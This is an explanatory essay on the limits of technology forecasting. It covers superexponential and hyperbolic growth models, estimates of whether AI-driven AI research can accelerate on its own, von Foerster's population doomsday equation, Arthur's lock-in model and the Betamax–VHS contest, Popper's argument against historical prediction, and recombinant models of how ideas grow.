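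But φ depends on both how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much each advance adds to the research effort. Suppose knowledge X grows at a rate proportional to RX^0.5, where R is the number of researchers. With R fixed, doubling X raises the pace of discovery by only 41 percent, so ideas are getting harder to find. In this case φ is 0.5, and the percentage growth rate of X falls. If each advance also funds a proportional increase in researchers, R rises in step with X, φ becomes 1.5, and growth is superexponential. If the exponent is −0.5 instead of 0.5, ideas get harder to find much faster, and φ is 0.5 even though the number of researchers still rises with X. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, an online discussion, makes the same point that growth can be superexponential despite diminishing returns if more output leads to more people.

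Thorstad's semiconductor figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find in one field. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings. If the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity was spread evenly over them, each doubling took about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. Progress would have accelerated without any additional engineers if each doubling had itself raised effective research effort by more than 14 percent. Hanson's observation about engineers suggests that better chips never raised it that much. Machines that do the research themselves might, because better chips would then add researchers directly.

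Thorstad has other objections that do not depend on ideas getting harder to find. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. A single observation of rising returns, such as Alan Turing's success in designing early computers, is little evidence that returns will keep rising through the many rounds of improvement that a singularity requires.

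These are good reasons to doubt that acceleration would last long enough to produce the vast superintelligence of the singularity hypothesis, but they give less support to long-range forecasts. If a technology accelerates for a while and then slows at an unknown level, its growth rate changes, and changing growth rates made the winner hard to identify.

### How strong is the feedback in AI research?

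AI developers now use AI to improve AI, so the size of φ in that field has become a practical question. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe exponentially growing inputs that meet diminishing returns. They multiply three yearly trends: computing power per dollar grows 1.5 times, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Rounded down, effective computing power grows tenfold a year, or ten-billionfold in a decade. Ability would grow linearly if each equal step required ten times more effective computing power, and exponentially if ability rose in proportion to it. Genewein and colleagues consider both outcomes possible, as well as anything in between. They add that AI speeding up AI research could in principle produce hyperbolic growth until frictions slow it into an S-curve.

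They warn that with exponential or hyperbolic growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", so a median forecast may be of little use to someone making a decision. How much this matters depends on how ability increases with computing power. Among the estimates of algorithmic progress that Genewein and colleagues cite, some are threefold a year and another is sixfold. Over a decade, that gap produces a thousandfold difference in effective computing power. But if ability advances one step for each tenfold increase in effective computing power, the lower estimate yields about 10.5 steps and the higher one 13.5.

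In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. They ask by what percentage the pace of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent and the human workforce and hardware stay the same. If the pace rises by more than 1 percent, progress accelerates on its own, which is the condition φ above 1. The result depends on whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder, and on how much the more capable models that better algorithms produce help developers find further improvements.

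After rearrangement, the condition requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, because each has grown about threefold a year.
- The response of research effort to ability is the proportional gain in effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. They found almost no direct evidence for this number.
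- The response of ability to algorithms is about 6.5 index points for each multiplication of efficiency by e.

One divided by 6.5 is 0.15, so self-sustaining acceleration requires each index point to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic that scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent a point, little more than half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

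The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. They expect the return per point to be rising, and if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, those points would have met the threshold. One estimate they list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they calculate. However, the AI company OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is therefore growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort yields less and the threshold rises. The calculation is weak evidence that the loop still falls short of the threshold, and no evidence that it will continue to do so.

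Even a forecaster who knew that acceleration had begun would not know which technologies it would reach. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely at first in work that machines can check themselves, such as software and mathematics, while messier fields lag. They also expect "growth spurts". If training needs two processes and AI improves only one, progress is fast until the other process accounts for nearly all the cost of training, and then progress stalls.

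Progress can be fast without amplifying itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows this with a model that weighs the strength of feedback against the rising difficulty of research. More productive researchers speed up progress without changing whether it amplifies itself. Self-amplification can also begin before any acceleration is visible, as in the early rows of the table of φ. It can arise across an industry that shares its improvements even if no single company has a strong enough feedback loop, so it might not appear in figures from Anthropic alone.

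### Twelve thousand years of world output

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman of the funder Open Philanthropy looked for superexponential growth in the longest economic record available. He modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE or earlier. He added random shocks to a growth equation and let their effects carry forward, so the model gives a range of possible paths, each with a probability, instead of one curve with one date.

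Roodman's equation fits the past well, and extending it forward leads to infinite output. A commenter on his essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory* summed up the result as a 50 percent chance of infinite output before 2047. A colleague of Roodman's, whose remarks open the discussion of diminishing returns cited earlier, reported a less extreme result, a 50 percent chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043. In a version of his work posted in 2026, Roodman contrasts his model with the reasonable view that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up.

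Roodman does not take the infinity literally. When he lets production use up natural resources, the infinities disappear and explosive growth can turn into collapse. He concludes that the good fit suggests the human system is unstable, more than that it is destined to keep growing.

The dates deserve less weight than the instability, because the process behind the fit has changed. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that world output accelerated over ten thousand years, while output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150 years. He attributes this partly to the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer. That shift weakened the feedback loop between population and invention in Kremer's model. AI could strengthen the loop again if economic output were spent on artificial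 researchers, but a curve fitted to the past cannot show when, or whether, that will happen.

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind falls due this year. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might improve its living conditions and grow faster. Their equation was

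N = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

where N is the number of people and the years left run to a date they called doomsday. This is hyperbolic growth with φ almost exactly 2. It missed the historical estimates by about 7 percent on average and reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster did not really believe that population would become infinite. He and his colleagues wanted to draw attention to population control, and joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death". They were serious about the fit, though, and calculated that Charlemagne, using the figures he could have had, would have placed doomsday within 300 years of their date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

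The narrow margin measured only the uncertainty within one equation. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a later web article with an interactive version of the model, a doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well with the exponent changed to 1.17. That modest change to the curve moves the date at which it reaches infinity by more than seventy years, many times the stated error.

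For a long time, though, the forecast did better than its critics might have expected. The equation gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, and Thorstad puts the actual number at 4 billion. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 *Science* piece titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms reports that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the forecast and doomsday. It fell behind the curve only between then and about 2000, when the equation gives 6.9 billion and the world had about 6.1 billion.

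Yet Sandberg dates the break to 1970. The two dates are consistent because the growth rate departed from the equation before the population did. The equation requires the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.7 percent a year in 1970 to 3.7 percent in 2000. The real rate peaked at about 2 percent in the late 1960s and then fell. *End of the world in 2026?* says the equation failed because it leaves out finite resources, but the demographic transition explains the change better, since birth rates fell while people were getting richer. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

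The doomsday equation gives a world population of about 1.7 trillion for early October 2026, five weeks before its predicted doomsday. The actual population is a little over 8 billion. Anyone who checked the forecast only against population size would have kept trusting it for about 25 years after the growth rate began to fall.

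## Why can self-reinforcing growth hide which technology will win?

Self-reinforcing growth can hide which technology will win because it magnifies early accidents that no forecaster could have known about. Von Foerster's population equation described the growth of a single quantity, but when two technologies compete for the same users, each one's growth can depend on which is ahead, so a small lead can change both growth rates.

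In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur describes an island where many cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. At first their choices are mixed. Once one side happens to get well ahead, the remaining drivers have a strong reason to join it. Anyone could predict that all the cars will end up on one side, but which side might depend on a chance event early on, such as a dog running into the road.

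### Where the feedback comes from

One source of self-reinforcing growth is learning by doing, in which people get better at making and using a technology as they gain experience with it. Arthur mentions supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once engineers had seen their designs fly.

Network effects make a product more useful to each owner as more people own it. Railways are an old example. *Path dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, explains that new railways have nearly always adopted the track gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred a different one.

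Complementary products, the things people need alongside a technology, have a similar effect. Video shops stock films in the format most of their customers own, which gives the next customer a reason to buy that format.

Expectations can also feed growth. If investors expect one technology to win, they pay for its factories, and the factories make it cheaper. Users form expectations too, and Arthur thought that even expectations "founded on very little" could become self-fulfilling. A well-known forecaster could therefore help make a forecast come true.

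Some technologies have the opposite kind of feedback. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because builders use up the best dam sites.

### Arthur's contest between two technologies

Arthur turned the island into a general model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* accepted it, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

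In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an old one. People come to the market one at a time, when their old machines wear out, and each person chooses once. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. The forecaster knows everything except the order of arrival.

Suppose people choosing between technologies A and B value their favourite 3.5 units more than the other, and each adoption adds 1 unit to a technology's value for everyone who chooses later. When A is 3 adoptions ahead, someone who prefers B still takes B, because 3 units don't outweigh 3.5. When A is 4 ahead, the same person takes A, and so does everyone afterwards, so A's lead can only grow. This is called lock-in, when an early lead has become too large for a rival to overcome.

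Until lock-in, A's lead rises or falls by 1 with equal probability, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. Mathematicians call this a random walk, and here it has a barrier at a lead of 4 either way. Because the next adopter is equally likely to move the lead up or down, A's chance of winning from any lead is the average of its chances from the leads on either side. The chance therefore rises in equal steps, from 0 when B is 4 ahead to 1 when A is 4 ahead:

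chance that A wins = (A's lead + 4) / 8

A has a 50 percent chance of winning at the start and a 75 percent chance once it leads by 2, which takes only two early customers who happen to like A. On average, lock-in comes after 16 adoptions. If A locks in then, with 10 adoptions to B's 6, and the next thousand people all adopt A, it ends up with more than 99 percent of the market.

Arthur calls the unknown details of timing "small events". They need not be truly random, since someone who knew when every old machine would wear out could work out the winner in advance. But Arthur argues that any economic model has limited resolution. Even a forecaster who knew the dates of all future wars and earthquakes could fail, because feedback can magnify events too small for the model to include. He compares this with weather forecasting, where eddies smaller than the gaps between weather stations can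 grow and cause large errors.

### When the winner is easier to see

Without feedback, the same random arrivals have little effect on a forecast's accuracy. Under constant returns, adoptions add nothing to a technology's value, so people always choose the one they prefer. A's lead still fluctuates, but it shrinks as a share of the market. The standard deviation of A's market share is 5 percentage points after 100 adoptions and half a point after 10,000. A forecast of an even split is therefore more accurate over longer periods, although nobody can predict which technology will be slightly ahead.

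Feedback also matters less when one technology is clearly more popular. If 60 percent of adopters prefer A and the barriers stay at 4, A wins 84 percent of the time. If the feedback is about a fifth as strong, which puts the barriers at 20, A wins more than 99.9 percent of the time. Weaker feedback lets many more people choose by taste before the contest ends, so the majority's preference is more likely to decide the winner. The winner is hardest to predict when the rivals are about equally attractive or the feedback is strong enough to end the contest early.

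Arthur's result also requires the feedback to continue. If the gains from learning run out, as they do near the top of an S-curve, the two technologies may share the market.

### The Pólya urn

An older model, the Pólya urn, produces an unpredictable split instead of a single winner. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 times 2/3, or one third. The chance of two blacks is also one third, which leaves one third for one of each. After any number of draws, every possible count of red draws is equally likely.

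Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, with every value equally likely. Pemantle notes that economists call this "lock-in", although here neither colour shuts the other out.

An urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour is much easier to forecast. The final share of red has a standard deviation of only about 3.5 percentage points around 50 percent, because one extra ball hardly changes a large total. For the same reason, a 60 percent share predicts the winner better late in a contest than early. Red has a 75 percent chance of a final share above half if it has 6 of 10 balls, and a 98 percent chance if it has 60 of 100. Kattuman and Lewis (2007), in *A Diagnostic for Lock-in*, use an urn of this kind to calculate how much stronger a firm's feedback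 must be to make up for a smaller starting share.

In theory, a small change to the urn makes the outcome predictable. Pemantle describes a version by Bernard Friedman in which each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only 1 of the other, the split tends to 50–50. But the average imbalance halves only when the number of draws is multiplied by a number about 150 digits long, which is far too slow to help forecast a real market.

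### Forecasts before and after lock-in

When growth reinforces itself, the difficulty of a forecast depends on the stage of the contest as well as on how far ahead the forecast extends. Suppose a forecaster in Arthur's model, with barriers at 4, always picks the current leader and tosses a coin if there is a tie.

| Adoptions so far | Chance that lock-in has happened | Chance of naming the eventual winner |
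| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 13% | 69% |
| 10 | 45% | 81% |
| 20 | 75% | 91% |
| 40 | 95% | 98% |

When two technologies are level, a forecaster has a 50 percent chance of naming the later leader, whether the forecast looks a hundred adoptions ahead or a million. If technology A leads by 2, it is certain to be ahead after one more adoption, but its chance of leading settles at 75 percent as the forecast looks further ahead. Once one technology has locked in, a forecast that it will lead is right however far ahead it looks. If growth rates instead keep wandering, the odds move toward 50 percent over time, however large the early lead.

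In the model, everyone buys one technology or the other, so the total number of adoptions can be easy to forecast even while the split is uncertain. Someone could correctly expect explosive growth in a market and still back the technology that disappears from it. Faster growth also means the same number of adoptions happens sooner, which leaves less time to learn from early sales before the outcome is settled.

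Real forecasters have the further problem of not knowing where the barriers are. Arthur dates petrol's decisive advantage over steam in North American cars to between 1896 and 1898. One or two petrol models happened to be better than the steam models of the time, and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. Yet dozens of forms of steam car still existed in 1904. If Arthur's dating is right, a buyer that year could easily have failed to see that petrol had already won.

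### Betamax against VHS

A forecaster could have made the opposite mistake with home video recorders, where an early lead looked secure but was not. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, traces the contest from April 1975, when Sony began selling the Betamax. Sony had a virtual monopoly of the American market for almost two years. In the summer of 1977, the American company RCA began selling machines that used VHS, a rival format from the Japanese company JVC.

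RCA's VHS machine cost $1,000 and recorded for four hours. Zenith, which sold Sony's Beta format under its own name, cut its price to $996, but within months VHS was outselling Beta in the United States. By mid-1979 the ratio was more than two to one. Beta's share of the world market was down to 12 percent by 1983, and a year later every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

Arthur told the story differently in 1990. In a passage quoted by Liebowitz and Margolis, he wrote that VHS and Beta appeared at about the same time and began with roughly equal shares. Luck and corporate manoeuvring then gave VHS a lead, which feedback enlarged. He added that if the claim that Beta was technically better was true, the market had chosen badly. IIASA, the research institute that issued his 1983 paper, states as fact in an article about him that Beta was technically better.

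Liebowitz and Margolis have the better evidence on both points. They show that VHS started two years behind Beta. The two machines used very similar technology, and an evidence review they quote found that Beta had no advantage in picture quality. *Consumer Reports* had rated VHS better twice, Beta better once and the two equal once. The important difference was cassette size. Sony wanted a paperback-sized cassette, while JVC's larger one held more tape and so always allowed longer recording at the same quality.

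Feedback probably still helped VHS complete its win. By the early 1980s a Beta machine could record for five hours, enough for almost any film, but Beta's share kept falling. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves think that if the market had stayed with Beta, it might have done no great harm.

Forecasting the leading format eight years ahead was much harder in 1976 than in 1984, when it was easy. In 1976, a forecaster who looked only at sales would have chosen Beta. One who asked what people wanted to record might have chosen VHS, since RCA had already said publicly that a successful home machine needed at least two hours of recording time. But even Sony, which knew the business well, guessed wrong about what customers wanted.

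### Can foresight and ownership prevent bad lock-in?

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects, and that some turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. But they doubt that markets often stay with a worse technology when people know of a better one and could switch at a reasonable cost.

In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B only 4, but B improves faster and becomes the better choice once more than thirty people have adopted it. If people look only at current values, the first adopter chooses A, which then improves, and nobody ever tries B.

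Foresight could prevent this. If early users benefit from later improvements, as they do in a network, and everyone expects many users, each person can see that B will be worth more. Ownership could also prevent it. A company that owns B can pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. The owner of A can do the same, but in a large market B eventually creates more value, so B's owner can afford to spend more.

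Arthur deliberately left owners out of his 1983 paper, which assumes technologies that anyone may use and lists strategic behaviour by owners among the open questions. He also took the opposite view to his critics on foresight. The summary of his 1989 article states that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse. In the example that Liebowitz and Margolis use, if a hundred people all expect one another to choose A, anyone who chooses B alone gets 4 instead of about 19. Everyone choosing A is then as stable as everyone choosing B, even if they all know that B would be better. Foresight alone cannot determine which outcome occurs, but an owner with enough money might.

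There is little historical evidence that markets get locked into inferior technologies. The best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes devised in 1873 to stop typewriter keys from jamming. The economist Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. He repeated a claim that typists who switch to the rival Dvorak layout recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed that history in 1990.

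They also object that nobody can know what a rejected technology would have become with a century of investment, so no one can refute claims about lost alternatives. They make this point about electric cars, but it also applies to steam cars. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam system for a car could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. That makes a better steam car plausible, but a design study is much weaker evidence than a century of actual use.

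Most of this dispute is about whether the market chooses well, which is a separate question from whether anyone can predict its choice. Liebowitz and Margolis grant that when rivals are equally good, a forecaster cannot use their efficiency to predict which will win. When one technology is recognisably better and has an owner who can profit from it, their argument is a good reason to expect it to win. But the merits of many technologies become clear only through use, and early in such a contest neither foresight nor ownership helps the forecaster much.

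### Rivals already on the market

Arthur's model covers a contest between two technologies that people can already buy, and no third is invented during it. All the uncertainty comes from the order in which ordinary customers arrive, so the results have no bearing on superintelligence. The model also doesn't support the idea of an opaque wall across the future, because some contests are being settled while others are just beginning.

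The history of home video shows how much such a model leaves out. Sony, Matsushita and JVC began making machines for the U-matic format in 1971, and Philips and an American company each released a home recorder in 1972. None of them succeeded in the home market. A forecaster comparing the formats available in 1972 would not have had Beta or VHS on the list.

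## Can a technology be predicted before anyone has thought of it?

Nobody can describe a future invention in full without inventing it, but people can sometimes foresee what an invention will do long before they know how it will work. For example, a forecaster in 1972 could reasonably have expected that someone would eventually sell a good home video recorder.

### Popper's argument

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history. He was attacking historicism, his name for theories such as Marx's that claim to find laws of historical development and deduce what comes next. The online essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* summarizes his argument: the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and rational or scientific methods cannot predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so they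 cannot predict the course of history, and historicism fails.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. In 1982 he published a logical proof of the claim that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

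One predictor might still predict another's results. A teacher often knows what a student is about to work out, but only because the teacher has already worked it out. A superintelligence might likewise foresee human discoveries but be unable to foresee its own. Popper's limit therefore differs from Vinge's, which comes from a gap in intelligence. Popper's limit also doesn't depend on accelerating progress, so it applied as much in 1800 as it does now.

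*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected a growing population to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food, managing land and limiting births. The example shows that new knowledge can make a forecast wrong. But Malthus could have made a better forecast without knowing any of the later methods, by guessing that farmers would keep finding ways to raise their yields.

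A published forecast also adds to what people know. McDonough argues that Marx helped to defeat his own prediction, because capitalists could read him, learn where their system was weak and repair it. A company that reads a forecast that a rival's technology will win can likewise fix the weaknesses in its own.

### How much of the wheel must a forecaster describe?

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, one person predicts to another that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because it has just been invented. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict such an invention, since saying what a wheel is amounts to inventing it.

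Predicting the wheel requires inventing it only if the prediction includes the difficult part. According to Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, people were casting metal alloys, digging canals and making harps before anyone invented the wheel, around 3500 BC. The difficult part was attaching a stationary platform to a rolling cylinder. Someone could have predicted a platform that rolls along the ground under a heavy load without solving that problem. That vaguer prediction would still have been useful to anyone deciding whether to build roads.

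### What the argument leaves open

Popper accepted that an economic theory can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and said his argument excluded historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge might influence the outcome. New knowledge will have little effect on next year's steel output, but probably a large effect on the economy of 2100.

The argument is also compatible with predicting that someone will solve a problem. In *On Aerial Navigation*, which began to appear in 1809, the English engineer George Cayley expected people to carry their families and goods through the air at 20 to 100 miles an hour. He knew this would require an engine that produced more power for its weight than muscles do. The Wright brothers didn't make their first powered flight until 1903. Cayley was right about the capability, the range of speeds and the obstacle, but he had expected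 success soon.

Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament was a shorter case of the same kind. He knew what the filament had to do and tried thousands of materials before he found one that worked. He could reasonably predict success before he could name the material.

Such cases are easy to find afterwards because the inventions arrived. *The same old historicism, now on AI* (Perone, 2017) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's list of technologies that people imagined during his childhood but never got, including domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars. Imagining a capability is weak evidence that it will come. Cayley had better grounds because he had worked out what a flying machine would need.

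Forecasters can also sometimes predict a rate of progress without knowing the discoveries behind it. For decades, computer makers could use Moore's law to estimate how many transistors the next chips would hold without knowing how engineers would fit them in.

Perone uses Popper against forecasts of the singularity, which he thinks are personal opinions about history presented as science. This objection is fair against anyone who claims that a scientific law fixes the date of each coming invention. It has less force against Vinge's prediction that people would create superhuman intelligence, because Vinge predicted a capability and left the design open, as Cayley had with flight. But Popper's argument doesn't make Vinge's prediction likely to be true.

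### Ideas made from pairs of ideas

Popper's argument gives no estimate of how soon unknown inventions will outnumber the known ones, but models of recombination, in which new ideas come from combining old ones, suggest a way to count them. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman compared combining ideas to cross-pollinating existing plants at a research station to get better varieties.

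A set of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A hundred ideas give 4,950 pairs and a thousand give 499,500, about a hundred times as many. Each successful pair is a new idea that inventors can combine with others. Once people had the light bulb, for example, they could make desk lamps and headlights.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, works through an example in which 1 percent of pairs of ideas yield a new one. The first 100 ideas yield 49 more, for a total of 149. These form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested, and testing them yields another 61 ideas. The total reaches about 320 after three rounds, 600 after four and 1,900 after five. Growth looks exponential at first, but about 1.6 million pairs are untested after round five and 153 million after round six, and from then on each round produces so many ideas that all the earlier ones together are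 negligible.

### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the set of things one step away from what already exists. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes his definition for chemistry, which covers molecules that do not exist yet but are "one reaction step away from the actual". When one of these things comes into existence, it brings others within reach.

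Kauffman and his colleagues put this into an equation that counts combinations of every size. *Biocosmology* (2022) explains its terms. In plain notation it is

M(t+1) = (1 − μ)M(t) + α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ + α₃C₃ + …

where M(t) is the number of things at step t, and μ is the share of them that dies out or becomes obsolete in each step. C₂ is the number of different pairs, C₃ the number of different triples, and so on. The α's are the proportions of these combinations that succeed, and they get smaller because larger combinations are harder to put together. Ten things form 45 pairs and 120 triples.

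*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) examines several versions of the equation and finds that the usual result is a long plateau followed by a sudden explosion. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) gives a formula for a version that runs continuously and treats combinations of all sizes alike. In that version, each new thing doubles the number of combinations, which doubles the pace of invention, so the next one takes half as long to arrive. If the equation reaches infinity in 1,000 years, an observer would see only three new things in the first 900, the first after 500 years and the second after 750. The tenth would arrive after 999 years, and the twentieth about eight hours before the end.

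The infinity comes from treating time as continuous. *Biocosmology* points out that every sum is finite in the step-by-step version, though the numbers soon become extremely large. Cortês and colleagues describe a version that begins with exponential growth instead of a plateau, and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* mentions models in which ageing prevents the singularity in some cases.

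The evidence that technology follows the equation is thin. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) reports a rough fit to the growing complexity of tools over 2.8 million years, and another to the growing complexity of living species. It treats the equation's wide reach as a sign that it captures something fundamental. But many equations, including von Foerster's for population, rise slowly and then suddenly, so a rough fit can't distinguish this one from the others. In a 2019 paper that *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes, Koppl, Kauffman and two colleagues argue that random tinkering made an industrial revolution inevitable somewhere, at some time. Even if they are right, a forecaster could not have used their model to predict an industrial revolution in eighteenth-century Britain, or to predict steam engines.

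Kauffman also claims that nobody can list the adjacent possible in advance. This is too strong for combinations of known things, since a computer could list all 4,950 pairs of a hundred named ideas. His claim is more persuasive about uses. People open paint tins and wedge doors with screwdrivers, and no procedure lists every use that someone might find. A list of pairs would also leave out how to make them work. A Stone Age list could have included "platform and rolling cylinder" with no hint of an axle. A list covering two steps ahead would need to include things made from the successful pairs, before anyone knew which pairs would succeed.

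### How long a list of candidates lasts

Suppose a forecaster lists all 1,000 known technologies that might one day grow explosively. The number of candidates grows by 10 percent a year, and in year 30 one of them takes off, with every candidate equally likely. By then there are 1.1^30, or about 17.4, times as many candidates as at the start, so the chance that the technology that takes off is on the original list is 1/17.4, or about 6 percent.

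| Yearly growth of the pool | Winner on today's list, year 10 | Winner on today's list, year 30 | Chance falls to 50% after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 35 years |
| 5% | 61% | 23% | 14 years |
| 10% | 39% | 6% | 7 years |
| 20% | 16% | 0.4% | 4 years |

The chance that the winner is on the list falls gradually, reaching 50 percent when the pool has doubled, so faster growth shortens the list's useful life. Picking out the winner is much harder than having it on the list. A forecaster who chose one of the 1,000 names at random would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of being right about year 30.

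If the pool of ideas grows by recombination, even short forecasts get worse over time, because existing ideas make up a shrinking share of the next round's stock. In the example where 1 percent of pairs succeed, the original 100 ideas make up 67 percent of the stock one round later, while the 1,900 ideas of round five make up about a tenth after another round.

Assuming equal chances is harsh on existing technologies, which often have factories, trained engineers and loyal users. If each of today's candidates is ten times as likely to win as each newcomer, the chance that the winner is on the list in year 30 rises from 6 to 38 percent, and it stays above half for 25 years instead of 7. A hundredfold advantage extends that to 48 years. Because the pool grows 10 percent a year, even a large advantage adds only a few decades. Newcomers could also have the advantage if they are made from better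 parts. If each is twice as likely to win as an old candidate, the year-30 chance falls from 6 percent to 3.

A delay between conception and success helps the forecaster more reliably. If every technology needed twenty years of development before it could succeed, a complete list of today's ideas would include every winner of the next twenty years. The chance that it includes the winner in year 30 would be 39 percent, because that winner must have joined the pool by year 10. If AI made progress ten times faster, as Forethought expects, the delay might shrink to two years, and the pool would also grow faster.

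All these figures depend on what counts as one candidate. Cayley's "flying machine" would have stayed on a list of capabilities throughout the nineteenth century, while a list of particular engines would have needed constant additions. A forecaster can make a list last longer by using broader descriptions, but these are less useful for deciding what to build or buy.

### Most combinations are useless

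There are far more possible combinations than serious candidates. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives chicken ice cream as an example of a pair nobody needs. If the useful share of combinations stays constant, useless pairs do not change the odds in the table, because they inflate today's list and the later pool by the same factor. The odds improve if the useful share falls. For example, if the pool grows by 10 percent a year while the useful share falls by 7 percent a year, the number of useful candidates grows by only 2.3 percent a year, and the chance after 30 years is 51 percent instead of 6 percent.

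Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, offers a reason why better combinations should become rarer. In his model, combinations vary in productivity. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with productivity that follows a bell curve centred on zero. When the best known method scores 0, half of all combinations beat it. At a score of 1 about one in six does, and at 5 researchers must examine more than three million to find a better one. But the number of possible combinations also grows explosively, and in Jones's model the two effects cancel, so productivity grows at a steady exponential rate. If that is right, forecasters may be able to extend the curve for lighting or transport without knowing which inventions will sustain it.

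Jones's result holds only if researchers can sort through the possibilities at no cost and spend money on just the promising ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described something similar in his own work, where useless combinations never came to mind. Weitzman assumed that testing ideas takes resources, and he concluded that growth is limited in the end less by the supply of possible ideas than by people's capacity to turn them into something usable.

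In the essay's example, this limit begins in round six. If testing a pair costs $1 million, the entire American economy of 2020, worth $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year. Testing all 1.6 million untested pairs in round five would take less than a tenth of that money. In round six, the full amount would cover fewer than one in seven untested pairs. After that, the number of tested ideas can grow only as fast as research spending, however many remain untested.

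Weitzman's limit helps forecasters because only combinations that someone has developed can take off. If research capacity grows by 2 to 5 percent a year, the number of developed candidates may grow at about that rate, and the first two rows of the table are a better guide than the last two. Forecasters can also see where the research money goes. But when researchers can test only a small part of the possible combinations, which one takes off depends partly on what they happen to try.

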